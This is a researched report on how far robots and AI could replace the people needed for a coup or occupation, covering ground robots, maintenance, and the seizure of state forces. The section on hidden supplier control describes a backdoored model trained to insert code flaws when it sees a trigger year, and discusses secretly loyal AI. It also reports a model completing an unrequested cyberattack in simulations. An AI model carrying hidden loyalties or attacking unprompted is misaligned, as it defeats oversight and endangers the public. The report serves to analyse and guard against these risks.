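The estimate that 1.4 to 7 million tireless machines could occupy the United States assumes each machine can do the whole job of a soldier or police officer, which no robot on sale in 2026 can do. Machines do much of the watching and some of the patrolling, but people do nearly all the searching and arresting. People also control many of the robots that look independent in videos.

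A remote-controlled robot has a human driver who watches its cameras and chooses every move. An autonomous robot does the task itself, though somebody may step in when it gets stuck. Remote control protects soldiers from bullets, but they can still refuse orders. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, so 100,000 remote-controlled robots would need 500,000 drivers. If one person could supervise 20 autonomous robots, 25,000 supervisors would be enough.

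| Task | What machines do now | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Cameras and drones record, and software picks out faces and number plates | Check the alerts and respond |
| Patrolling | Wheeled and four-legged robots follow set routes | Deal with faults and with anyone who interferes |
| Checking people | Gates compare faces with passports, and scanners look for weapons | Sort out false alarms and search bags |
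| Searching buildings | Quadrupeds climb stairs and send back video | Usually steer, then go in themselves |
| Detaining | Very little, apart from a few battlefield surrenders | Restrain, search and transport prisoners |
| Controlling crowds | Drones film, broadcast orders and sometimes drop tear gas | Hold lines and make arrests |
| Guarding a site | Sensors raise alarms, and a few remote-controlled guns can fire | Approve the shooting, reload and repair |

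### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine's army provides the best evidence of what ground robots can do in routine use. Manufacturers delivered 15,000 of them to frontline units in 2025, up from 2,000 in 2024, according to Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*. Most are low wheeled or tracked vehicles. Ground robots carried out 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026). Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) gives 31,398 for October, or about 1,000 a day. Units earn points for these missions, so few missions are likely to go unrecorded.

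Nearly all of this work is haulage. Roman Tkachenko, a co-founder of the manufacturer Tencore, said in July that only "a very small number" of its robots had combat roles (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*). Robots carry out at most 0.3 percent of medical evacuations, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026). In one evacuation near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a robot took 12 hours to travel about 12 km each way, according to the defence website War on the Rocks. A drone hit the robot on the journey, and its operators briefly lost contact with it.

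Ground robots' few combat missions are still impressive. *These terrifying robots could be the future of war* (Noone, 2026) describes how operators used three aerial drones and two ground robots with heavy machine guns to kill a five-man Russian squad hiding in small buildings. In late 2025, a single armed robot reportedly held a frontline position for 45 days. People controlled it remotely, and it needed maintenance and fresh ammunition every 48 hours (Kirichenko, 2026, *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*). Small Wars Journal (2026) puts the price of such a robot at $10,000 to $30,000 and reports a Ukrainian spokesperson's complaint that there is never enough battery life or ammunition.

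A guard outside a ministry has to recognize the staff and let them in, whereas a robot holding a trench can treat almost anyone who approaches as an enemy.

So far, robots have done more to save lives than to reduce the number of people needed. Captain Oleksandr Yabchanka of the Da Vinci Wolves battalion said in 2025 that each robot needs a crew and that his side had reduced risk but not personnel, according to the Finnish outlet Verkkouutiset's *Näin taistelurobotit moukaroivat hyökkääjää*. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) also notes that robots need operators, and predicts that they will help infantry more than replace them for the foreseeable future. Some commanders expect robots to replace more soldiers. Andrii Biletskyi's Third Army Corps aims to replace about a third of its frontline troops with unmanned systems by the end of 2026, according to Mint's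 *Unmanned frontline* (2026). Even if it succeeds, many of those soldiers may move to jobs operating or maintaining the robots.

Robots also can't operate continuously yet. One Ukrainian unit's Termit robot made 18 trips in a month and was moving for a total of 88.5 hours, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*. That is about half the hours a full-time employee works. The robot could probably run for longer, since it might have been idle because nobody needed it or because the route was too dangerous.

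Ground robots are only beginning to operate autonomously. UA.News relays a National Guard regiment's claim that a robot drove nearly 20 km on a combat mission without an operator's help. Soldiers had scanned the route with a laser beforehand to make a 3D model of it. Scanning is hard under fire, but a government could scan every street in its own capital at its own pace. City robots would also have paved roads and good mobile coverage, and they would rarely meet attack drones. They would struggle indoors, with stairs, locked doors and furniture.

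### Robots with the police

Some police already use robots indoors. By late 2025, more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada had Spot, a quadruped made by Boston Dynamics that can climb stairs and, with an optional arm, open doors. It runs for about 90 minutes on a charge, so guarding a building day and night takes at least two robots.

Massachusetts state police sent a Spot robot into a house in 2024 to find an armed man. Operating it by remote control, officers searched two floors and found him in the basement. He knocked the robot over, but it got up and began following him up the stairs. He then knocked it over again and shot it. The robot had done the most dangerous part of the search, but officers still had to use tear gas and arrest the man themselves.

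Chinese police are experimenting more publicly. In 2025 a humanoid walked beside officers in Shenzhen and waved to passers-by, and a company in Wenzhou showed off a ball-shaped patrol robot that can fire nets. That November the manufacturer UBTech announced a contract worth 264 million yuan (about $37 million) for humanoids to guide travellers, patrol and help with inspections at border crossings in Guangxi. The contract is evidence that officials want such robots, but not that the robots can do a border guard's job. Some evidence is fake, including a popular AI-generated video of Chinese humanoids running across a shooting range with machine guns (Steinwehr 2026, *Fact check*).

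### Humanoids on trial

The American startup Foundation Future Industries sent two of its Phantom MK-1 humanoids to Ukraine in February 2026, where they tested supply work. The company called this the first known deployment of humanoids in a combat zone. The Next Web reports that the robots can carry about 44 pounds (20 kg) but are not waterproof and lack the battery life for sustained use. Mint describes a new Ukrainian wheeled robot that can reportedly carry 300 kg for 37 km. Parakilas (2026), in *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?*, concludes that wheeled machines still have decisive advantages in cost, endurance and survivability.

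Foundation, which has robots to sell, forecasts that its next version will run for about six hours, withstand the weather, get up after a fall and have better hands, according to Hiru News' *Could humanoid robots be heading for the battlefield*. It aims to make at least 40,000 a year by the end of 2027, 2.5 times the number of humanoids made worldwide in 2025.

*Rise of the AI soldiers* (The Independent, Uganda, 2026) reports that the company also planned tests with the US Marine Corps to teach the robots to place explosives on doors, and was discussing border patrols with the Department of Homeland Security. The company says a human will have to approve any use of weapons. According to the article, Pentagon rules also require this, but the Pentagon's 2023 directive is looser, requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment". Either limit is a policy that a president could change.

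A humanoid robot that could get through a door would still struggle with police work, which consists largely of moving around unfamiliar buildings and reacting to unexpected events. Both remain extremely difficult for robots, the roboticist Robert Griffin told The Business Standard for its article *Could humanoid robots become the next soldiers on the battlefield?*

### Telling a threat from a bystander

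Recognising a threat is hard even for a stationary machine. In 2024 New York's police tested AI weapons scanners in subway stations. In 2,749 scans, the scanners found 12 knives and no guns, and raised 118 false alarms, so about 91% of alarms were false. In October 2025 a gun-detection system at a Baltimore County high school mistook a teenager's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him.

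A human officer can usually correct such a mistake by looking in the bag. An armed robot that acted on every alarm would be far more dangerous. If it wrongly identified one person in 1,000 as a threat, a checkpoint that handled 10,000 people a day would produce ten victims a day. A cruel regime might accept those deaths, but other people would have less reason to obey because obeying would not reliably keep them safe.

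People also interfere with robots on purpose. In 2023 activists in San Francisco found that they could stop a driverless taxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, crowds set fire to several Waymo taxis, and the company then suspended service in the area. Arming robots would keep some people away, but a robot in a crowd would still need to tell an attacker from someone who had stumbled into it.

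Waymo's taxis also show that remote support can fall behind when many robots need help at once. The taxis normally drive themselves and occasionally send a remote worker a request to confirm what they see. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, so many taxis sent requests at the same time that the answers came late, and stationary taxis blocked streets. A regime that relied on one supervisor for every 20 robots could have the same problem on the first day of a general strike.

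### Is the body or the software holding robots back?

A sudden advance in AI could quickly make thousands of existing robots much more useful if weak software is their main limit, but if their bodies are inadequate, someone has to design and build better ones first.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, argues for the second view in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Humanoid companies mostly train their robots on video and recorded movements, which contain little information about touch. Brooks shows the importance of touch with an experiment in which a woman lights a match easily, then takes several times as long after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. He also warns that a full-sized walking robot is dangerous to stand near, because it puts a lot of energy into staying upright and releases it when it falls.

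Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* collects figures that support him. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while one robot hand is advertised as having 17 sensors and another, from Unitree, has 94. An average man can lift at least 40 kg with two hands, but one of the most advanced robot hands can hold only 4 kg. Better artificial skin and muscles need new materials, and researchers have to test whether those materials survive a month of hard use. AI could suggest better designs and reduce the number of tests, but it probably wouldn't eliminate them.

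Binder thinks hardware is not the bottleneck. He notes that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and later used remotely controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable, though the wearer gets some feedback from the cable pulling on the shoulder. In her debate with Lee, Cotra also leans towards the "brains" being a bigger problem than the bodies, as she thinks they were for self-driving cars. Lee's doubts about durability and repair would remain even if the hands were good enough.

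A reader of Inference Magazine argued that people learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, so a superintelligent AI should do at least as well. On this view, robots will soon be able to do whatever a skilled person can already make them do by remote control.

That suggests a good test, which is to have the same robot do the same job twice, once controlled by a skilled human and once by software. If only the human succeeds, the problem is the software. If both fail, the problem is the robot's body, its sensors or its link to the operator.

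The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a 2025 competition organised by Stanford researchers, came close to this. Human operators completed 50 long household tasks with a simulated robot, and teams trained software on 10,000 recordings of the operators' work. The winning software scored about 26 percent, including credit for partly finished tasks. This supports Binder and Cotra, but a simulated robot never wears out or overheats, and simulated objects are easier to handle than real ones.

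Software does much better on a few practised tasks. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported success rates above 90 percent on most of the jobs it tested, such as assembling boxes, and its robot made coffee for 13 hours. But small failure rates compound over longer jobs. If a robot has a 95 percent chance of completing each step of a 20-step search, it finishes the whole search only 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it finishes 82 percent of the time.

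Experience with real machines gives less support to the view that software is the main limit on robots. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried 1X's Neo humanoid in 2025, it took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher, even with a human operator controlling it. Jorge Rivero, who wrote the Modern War Institute article, once spent nearly 40 minutes steering a bomb-disposal robot down a shallow ravine in Afghanistan because none of its four cameras showed clearly what its tracks were about to hit. His team's most common cause of failure was losing contact with the robot. An onboard AI would solve the contact problem, but it would still be limited to what the four cameras showed.

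Ukraine uses ground robots on a much larger scale. Humans already control nearly all of them remotely, yet the robots still mostly carry supplies. If a perfect AI took over, the immediate gain would be fewer operators and less trouble from jamming. That would be very valuable to plotters who can't trust soldiers, but the robots still couldn't climb through a window or handcuff anyone.

The best evidence over the next few years would come from testing robots on police tasks, under both kinds of control, in buildings they have never seen and with people trying to obstruct them. Cotra also wants to know whether anybody could build an excellent robot hand for $100 million. If so, the difficulty is cost, which mass production might reduce. Lee is watching the price and repairability of humanoids, and says a rapid rise in their numbers would suggest he is wrong.

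### Doing the job without humanoids

A regime doesn't need a machine that can do everything an officer does. Lee suggests that cheap robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned equipment with, for example, bigger knobs. A government can likewise redesign parts of a city so that simpler machines can control them. A steel gate with an electronic lock needs no balance or dexterity to keep people out of a building, and cameras can watch a corridor more cheaply than a walking robot.

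British airports and rail terminals have more than 270 automated passport gates, which compare a traveller's face with the photo on the passport's chip. The gates do many routine checks that officers would otherwise do, and officers nearby deal with the people the gates reject. When the gates failed across the country in May 2024, passengers queued for hours because there weren't enough officers to replace them.

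Locks and gates work well for keeping people out of a few important buildings or keeping prisoners in, but they can't find somebody who stays at home or disperse a crowd in the street. They also need someone to defend them. Israel's high fence along the Gaza border had cameras, sensors and remote-controlled machine guns. On 7 October 2023, Hamas used small drones to disable cameras, communications towers and some of the guns, then broke through in dozens of places. Israel had too few soldiers nearby to stop them.

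## What keeps an autonomous force running?

Even a robot that could do a guard's whole job would need somebody to charge, move, repair and eventually replace it. This work is called sustainment. In 2026 people still do almost all of it, and a force of unmanned machines often has more people than machines.

### One robot's week

The Tarhan is a Ukrainian cargo robot, basically a box on wheels that carries nearly 200 kg. Frontliner's *Robotic warfare* describes one making a night supply run, and accounts from other Ukrainian units describe the rest of a typical week.

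Most robots take four to eight months to get from the manufacturer to the unit, a robot company commander tells Liuksikov (2025) in *The Winner is Not the One Who Invented the Technology*. Before a robot enters service, mechanics also solder on extra radio equipment, program it and test it, which takes one brigade about a week, according to CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine’s Frontline*.

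The robot might then make four trips a week of about five hours each, the average for the Termit robot that the Lowy Institute described. Before each trip, mechanics put it on a trailer and a driver takes it towards the front. Soldiers load it with ammunition, water and cigarettes. An operator dozens of kilometres away then steers it the rest of the way at about 8 km/h, often with a navigator's help. Afterwards the robot goes back on the trailer, and soldiers charge it overnight from a generator or the power grid.

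Robots also get stuck and damaged. When debris jams a robot's tracks, one team sends a second robot with a hook welded onto it to tow the first one home. If a drone hits a robot, mechanics try to repair the robot. Spare parts are a problem because Ukraine uses what the commander Liuksikov interviewed calls a "zoo" of models, with different batteries, motors and wheels.

| Step | Who does it now | What better software could take over |
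|---|---|---|
| Charging | Soldiers with generators or grid power | Scheduling, but not plugging in |
| Transport | Drivers, loaders and armed escorts | Planning and perhaps driving |
| Steering | An operator, a navigator and people who watch from above | Most of it |
| Recovery and repair | Operators and mechanics | Finding some faults |
| Software updates | Programmers in the unit and at the manufacturer | Most of it |
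| Replacement | Factory workers, officials and volunteer fundraisers | Design and paperwork |

A sudden improvement in AI would therefore remove many of the people at screens long before it removed the people with spanners and trailers.

### How many people does it take?

Korshak, in *Your Questions About UGVs, a.k.a Ground Robots*, describes a visit to a Ukrainian battalion that ran "dozens" of ground robots for its brigade. Korshak guessed that the battalion had 200 to 250 people, which is about two to ten people per robot if "dozens" means 24 to 99. The commander could run most of the robots for a short surge, but he didn't have nearly enough people to keep them all running constantly.

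Large military drones need even more people. The US Air Force counts their work in patrols, each of which keeps one aircraft over an area around the clock and usually needs about four aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* puts the staff for each Predator or Reaper patrol at about 170 people. At that rate, the 65 patrols the Air Force was flying in 2015 would have needed about 11,000 people. The Air Force had filled only about 83 percent of its drone pilot posts that year and was still short of pilots and sensor operators in 2020, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Unmanned Aerial Systems*.

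Software could replace many of these people. A patrol by the larger Global Hawk took about 260 people, about 160 of whom analysed its images. If AI did all the analysis, about 100 people would still be needed, including the mechanics.

Some aircraft need far more hours of maintenance than they spend flying. In 2009 The Washington Post reported that the F-22, an American stealth fighter, needed more than 30 hours of maintenance for every hour in the air, largely because of its delicate radar-absorbing skin. Ground robots are much simpler, but the armed robot in Kirichenko's account needed about 22 service visits to hold one post for 45 days.

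Rich militaries can also struggle to keep their machines working. According to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), American F-35 fighters could fly at least one of their assigned missions 67 percent of the time in 2021, but only 44 percent in 2025. They could fly all of their missions only 25 percent of the time, according to Defense News' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026). Air Force officials partly blamed scarce parts, corrosion, and software delays that had left some new jets unable to perform their missions. The Pentagon has a $13.7 billion plan to improve readiness by 2030, but GAO warns that industry may not be able to make enough parts. The F-35 is a crewed jet and one of the world's most complicated machines, so a wheeled robot should be ready for use much more often.

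### How long do the machines last?

Estimates of Ukraine's monthly drone losses are old and inconsistent. In 2023 RUSI put them at about 10,000, based on interviews with three unnamed Ukrainian officers, according to UAS Vision. Business Insider's *Russia and Ukraine are filling the sky with drones* (2023) cites a Ukrainian official's figure from that August of 40 to 45 a day, or about 1,300 a month. He counted only reconnaissance drones, and he may have wanted to play the losses down.

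Ukraine now uses about 9,000 drones a day, or 270,000 a month. Most FPV drones fly only once, so monthly losses are probably well over 100,000. Heavy bomber drones come back, but CEPA reports that they wear out after roughly 100 missions.

Reports on ground robots vary just as widely. A soldier from the Khartiia Corps told NV (2026) that a supply robot survives only three or four missions near Kupyansk, and that robots' lifespans are shrinking quickly. A company in the 92nd Assault Brigade lost two robots in 60 missions, according to Small Wars Journal. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that one brigade was losing two to five a day in late 2025. The brigade Korshak visited lost less than one a week.

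Ukraine's robot purchases help narrow this range. Its robots ran about 25,000 missions in August 2026, so it would have lost about 7,000 of them that month if robots everywhere lasted three or four missions, or about 800 if they lasted 30. NV reports that the defence ministry signed contracts for more than 22,000 robots between January and late July, or about 3,100 a month. If deliveries keep up with those orders and the fleet isn't shrinking, the average robot must last at least eight missions.

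Mines and attack drones cause most of these losses. A regime's robots would last much longer in a quiet capital, unless part of the army fought back.

### How many replacements would a force need?

Suppose a force has *N* machines. It loses a share *L* of them each month, and a share *R* is under repair at any time. If the force replaces every loss, then

usable machines = *N* × (1 − *R*)

monthly replacements = *N* × *L*

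The table applies this to forces of 10,000 and 1 million. The first two rows use invented rates, while the third is closer to the evidence from the front. A robot that makes 18 trips a month, with a one-in-30 chance of loss on each, has about a 46 percent chance of being lost within the month. F-35s are out of action slightly more than half the time.

| Conditions | *L* | *R* | Usable out of 10,000 | Monthly replacements | Usable out of 1 million | Monthly replacements |
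|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet city | 2% | 10% | 9,000 | 200 | 900,000 | 20,000 |
| Frequent sabotage | 10% | 25% | 7,500 | 1,000 | 750,000 | 100,000 |
| Open warfare | 50% | 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |

The world produced an average of roughly 8,000 humanoid and quadruped robots a month in 2025. To keep running, a force of 10,000 such robots facing frequent sabotage would need an eighth of that output. A force of a million would need two and a half times the world's output, even in a quiet city.

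The same formula gives the largest force a factory can sustain. If it makes *P* machines a month, the force stops growing when losses equal production, at *N* = *P*/*L*, where *L* is the monthly loss rate. Total production of humanoids and quadrupeds at the 2025 rate could sustain a force of about 400,000 if 2 percent were lost each month, but only about 80,000 if 10 percent were. So a group that builds a large force over several years still needs a large industry to replace its losses.

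Occupying the United States with 1.4 million usable machines, the low estimate, would take almost 1.9 million if a quarter were always under repair.

### Who could refuse?

Anyone whose work the force still needs has a chance to refuse. Suppose each robot works 100 hours a week and needs an hour of repair for every 20 hours of work. A mechanic who works 40 hours a week could look after eight robots, so 10,000 robots would need 1,250 mechanics and a million would need 125,000. These rates are guesses, but a regime with a million robots would probably depend on many people it couldn't easily replace.

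A strike by mechanics could disable a robot force faster than a strike by factory workers. Suppose robots run for an average of 30 days between breakdowns and each repair takes 10 days. A quarter of the robots are then under repair at any time, so a force of 10,000 has 7,500 usable. If the mechanics stopped work and breakdowns continued at the same rate, only about 2,800 robots would still be working after a month. If the factory stopped instead, while repairs continued and the force lost 10 percent of its robots a month, 6,750 would still be usable after a month.

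In 1974 workers at a Rolls-Royce factory in East Kilbride, Scotland, found some of the Chilean air force's engines in for servicing and refused to work on them. The air force's Hawker Hunter jets had bombed Chile's presidential palace in September 1973, during the coup that brought the dictator General Augusto Pinochet to power. One worker wrote "black", the union term for work that members refuse to touch, on the main components. The Herald reports that eight engines stayed at the factory for four years until they disappeared overnight.

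The boycott's effect on Pinochet is less certain. Jacobin's *Grounding Pinochet* (2018) says no other factory in the world serviced these engines and that the boycott grounded most of his air force for years. Left Foot Forward's *A Scottish boycott grounded half the Chilean air force for four years* (2015) makes a smaller claim in its title. Both are left-wing publications that admire the workers. A Hunter has only one engine, so holding eight engines could directly ground at most eight jets. The larger claims can be true only if the air force also had nowhere to send engines that wore out later. In 2015, Chile's democratic government gave three of the workers its highest honour for foreign civilians in recognition of the boycott.

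The refusal lasted partly because Pinochet couldn't arrest anybody in Scotland. Even so, Workers' Liberty, a socialist group, says that managers, the government and union leaders eventually forced the workers to end the boycott. Mechanics living under the regime they wanted to resist would face much worse pressure. They could still work slowly or badly, which is harder to punish because a bad repair can look like an honest mistake. The Scottish workers reportedly left bolts loose and stored the engines outside without protection from corrosion.

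### Could a regime do without the mechanics?

A force can avoid repairs by using disposable machines. This works well for FPV drones that explode when used, and a group could stockpile thousands of them before it acted. It works less well for machines that have to guard a building for months. If a $30,000 robot lasted three months without repairs, keeping one in service would cost $120,000 a year. For 10,000 robots that is $1.2 billion a year, which a very rich group could pay, but for a million it is $120 billion. A force of a million would also need 4 million new robots made and delivered each year, so the regime would need fewer mechanics but many more factory and transport workers, unless robots did those jobs too.

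Robots might also repair one another. The closest example in Ukraine is the robot with the hook, but a person drives it, and it only brings broken robots back to the mechanics. Charging is much easier to automate, and in 2025 UBTech showed a humanoid that changes its own battery. A company that made only one model could design it to let a simple machine swap a whole leg or motor, whereas mechanics in Ukraine have to deal with dozens of models and battle damage. Even if robots did 95 percent of the repairs, the million-robot force in the example above would still need more than 6,000 human mechanics. These mechanics would probably get the hardest faults, so they would be difficult to replace.

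The strongest counterargument is that a coup may be over before maintenance matters. A force of 10,000 machines loses about 100 in three days at a loss rate of 10 percent a month, and fewer than 700 at 50 percent. Plotters can choose the date, so they can repair and charge everything beforehand. A crew too small for constant operations may also be large enough for a surge, as it was in the battalion Korshak visited. In Chile, the jets bombed the palace months before workers in East Kilbride refused to service their engines, and Pinochet stayed in power until 1990.

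## Could a group use the state's existing forces instead of building its own?

A group that builds a robot force needs years of factory output and then a permanent supply of mechanics. A modern state already has the mechanics, along with weapons, cameras, databases and the networks that connect them. If plotters could take these over, the skeptics' objection that building a force takes years would no longer apply. The plotters would also have much less to hide, because armies buy weapons routinely.

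Nearly all coups use the state's own forces, and the plotters' main problem is that the people in those forces may disobey. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops and police to the National Assembly. He legally commanded a large army, but many of the soldiers moved slowly and avoided violence. Senior officers later testified that they had been ordered to drag lawmakers out of the building and had not done so. Within three hours, 190 lawmakers had got inside and voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. If he had sent autonomous machines, the outcome would have depended on whose orders their designers had built them to follow.

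### Three ways to take over a force

| Route | What the plotters would gain | Who would still have to act |
|---|---|---|
| A leader misuses lawful authority | Everything the leader already commands, including its fuel, parts and mechanics | Commanders and operators who pass on or carry out the orders |
| A supplier hides control in its products | The machines that run the supplier's software | Officials who buy the machines, and soldiers who arm and deploy them |
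| An outsider breaks in | Control of some systems for a while, or their failure | The same soldiers, and defenders who react too late |

A president or general already has lawful authority over the state's forces, so they don't need to break into military systems. Forethought notes that today's military AI follows instructions, and that human operators are responsible for ensuring those instructions are legal. If the army removes the operator, it also removes this legal check, unless somebody builds one into the machine.

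A president could begin with the civil service. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president installs AI throughout the executive branch, with only minimal checks on whether his instructions are legal. Some officials resign in protest, but he still replaces staff with AI systems loyal to him. Governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use, so cheap AI labour would let him investigate every opponent for every minor offence. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that he treats this gradual removal of checks as a different threat from a military coup, but that the two can combine.

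**Hidden control by a supplier.** Suppliers can already stop some military machines from working, but they can redirect them only when the suppliers' own software makes the decisions. In September 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to switch on its Starlink satellite internet near Crimea, so that naval drones could attack the Russian fleet. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, refused. He couldn't have ordered the drones to attack somebody else, because Ukrainians were steering them.

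In a 2025 interview, Davidson described an experiment by the AI company Anthropic that tested a crude version of a hidden instruction. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when it could see that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when it was 2024. Davidson said undetectable secret loyalties were not yet a risk, because someone who tried a million inputs would probably notice something wrong. The host, Rob Wiblin, replied that testers who don't know what triggers the behaviour may never see it. Both points apply to 2025 models, and models have become much more capable since.

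Davidson also thinks a deliberate secret loyalty is more feasible than hidden goals that an AI develops by accident, because skilled people or AIs would be working to install and conceal it. The army's own tests might come too late if the AI systems inside the company were already loyal to its head.

An outside intruder needs neither a government position nor a contract, but has the least reliable control over whatever forces he takes. How much he could gain depends on how far states have automated their forces and how well they protect them.

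### How much of a modern force runs without people?

Software already finds targets much faster than people can. The US military uses Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that analyses images and other intelligence. Steckler cites an official who said Maven raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude model raised it to 5,000. In the first 38 days of the war with Iran, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. That is far below 5,000, which suggests that finding targets no longer limited the strikes. Aircraft, ammunition and human approval probably mattered more.

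Many people are involved in attacking a target seen on a screen, and each of them could delay or refuse an illegal order. Before a medium-sized US Army drone takes off, somebody has to approve the flight schedule, assess the risks, brief the crew and inspect the aircraft. Pilots told Steckler that getting permission to fire took about five minutes in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s.

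The United States also has few autonomous machines to take over. In 2023 the Pentagon promised to deliver thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but by August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds of drones, according to Steckler. The Army now hopes to make or buy millions of drones within two or three years. Steckler thinks most of them may still need an operator, alongside a much smaller number of large autonomous drones. GAO, the US government's audit office, says the Pentagon usually develops weapons through a slow, linear process that recent reforms have not changed. So a group that wants to use a state's robots may have to wait years for the state to get them.

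Even the most heavily networked weapons have crews. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, describes the American missile defence system, which joins seven types of weapon to sensors on land and at sea around the world. The report says the system relies on "warfighter integration", meaning that soldiers and sailors have to make the parts work together. Missile interceptors would also be of little use for controlling a capital.

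Police surveillance is further along, because cameras and databases don't need to move or use force. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that an officer in Texas had searched more than 83,000 number-plate cameras across the United States for a woman who had had an abortion. A single user with an ordinary account could therefore look for someone almost nationwide. Anyone who took over such a system wouldn't need to install their own cameras.

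Arrests still require police officers. London's Metropolitan Police said its live facial recognition cameras scanned about 3 million faces in the year to September 2025 and led to 962 arrests. Officers had to check each match, stop the person and make the arrest.

### What audits of American weapons found

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) provides the best public evidence on whether outsiders could take over weapons. It reviews the results of security tests that the Pentagon ran on its own weapons in development between 2012 and 2017. Nearly all the major programmes tested had flaws that could have stopped the weapon from doing its job.

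Testers took full or partial control of systems with fairly simple tools, and operators often failed to notice. Two people got into one system within an hour and controlled all of it within a day. Another team made a message appear on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. A third worked undetected for several weeks. When one team forced a system to restart, the operators suspected nothing because the system often crashed anyway. Managers sometimes already knew about the flaws, and one programme had fixed only 1 of the 20 that an earlier test had found.

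These results are alarming, but they don't show that anyone could use American weapons for a coup. The programmes could still fix the flaws before the weapons entered service. GAO didn't name the systems, and its definition of a weapon system includes radios and satellites as well as aircraft and ships, so outsiders can't tell whether the two testers had taken over a missile or a radio. The tests also mainly covered one system at a time. GAO published no results in which testers commanded many weapons together against their owner, which a coup by hacking would require.

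The tests may also have missed a lot. Most lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours, whereas a determined attacker could spend years. Some programme managers objected that the testers had more information and access than a real enemy would. Officials from the test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that real enemies don't face the same limits on time and money. For a coup, that extra access is realistic, since the plotters may be officers or suppliers. One weapon kept out remote attackers but not people with physical access to it.

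Later reports describe progress but don't show whether weapons have become hard to break into. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) found that the Pentagon was testing more and earlier, but three of the five programmes it examined had signed contracts with no cybersecurity requirements. Pentagon guidance warns, "if it is not in the contract, do not expect to get it." The Army issued advice on writing such contracts in 2022. The Navy expects to finish its own advice by the end of fiscal year 2028, a decade after the first audit.

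The rules are stricter now. *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*, a web page from the Pentagon's Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, says that every system needs security tests during development, including prototypes that may later join military networks. But the Pentagon has fewer people to check the results. In 2025 it ordered DOT&E to cut its staff by nearly 74 percent, according to Steckler. Legis1, a site that follows the US Congress, reports a June 2026 GAO finding that such cuts had limited the office's ability to oversee testing across 173 weapons programmes. In March 2026 DOT&E said it had too little data to judge whether the systems that US Cyber Command uses for its operations would keep working under a cyberattack.

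### Why breaking in is different from taking command

An intruder may be able to read a system's data, but that is more useful for spying than for seizing power. Disabling the system is more useful for a coup, which can succeed if loyal units fail to respond. To command a force, the intruder has to give many machines orders that they accept, know where they are and what they are carrying, and stop their owners from regaining control or switching them off.

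The best-known cyberattacks have damaged or disabled equipment. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked perhaps a thousand Iranian centrifuges before researchers discovered it in 2010, but it didn't let anyone else run the plant. Just before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including some that served the Ukrainian military. Ukrainian forces had other ways to communicate and kept fighting.

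An intruder's chance of keeping control also falls over time. If the owner had a 5 percent chance each hour of regaining control, the intruder would have a 74 percent chance of still being in control after six hours, 29 percent after one day, and less than 3 percent after three days. The 5 percent is invented, but it shows why hacking is much more useful on the first night of a coup than during the following week.

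Armies can make it harder to seize command of their forces. American nuclear weapons have coded locks, and missile crews need two people to launch. An ordinary drone can have a physical switch that lets a nearby mechanic shut it off regardless of its software, and soldiers can keep its ammunition in a separate locked store. Separate networks stop one break-in from reaching everything, although GAO found that weapons often have more connections than the officials in charge of them realise. If several suppliers write the software, a flaw in one product may not exist in the others. These barriers hinder outsiders more than suppliers, and they barely affect a president who can order the officers with the keys to use them.

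AI has become much better at hacking. In September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The Next Web reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, and that the model completed an attack nobody had requested in 29.2 percent of simulated runs. But such simulations usually lack alert human defenders and can't reproduce the unusual hardware inside weapons.

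Forethought concluded in April 2025 that military systems weren't yet autonomous or widespread enough for hacking to enable a coup. AI progress since then doesn't change that conclusion much. Even a perfect hacker who took over today's drones would need pilots for most of them, but might disable enough systems to help plotters who already have soldiers.

### Safeguards, and what is wrong with them

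Forethought proposes that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could require approval from several senior officials, perhaps with a veto for judges. The table shows how this would help block illegal orders but could also hold up legal ones, assuming that each official has a 50 percent chance of approving an illegal order and a 5 percent chance of being unreachable when a legal order is urgent.

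| Approvals needed | Illegal order goes through | Legal order gets stuck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
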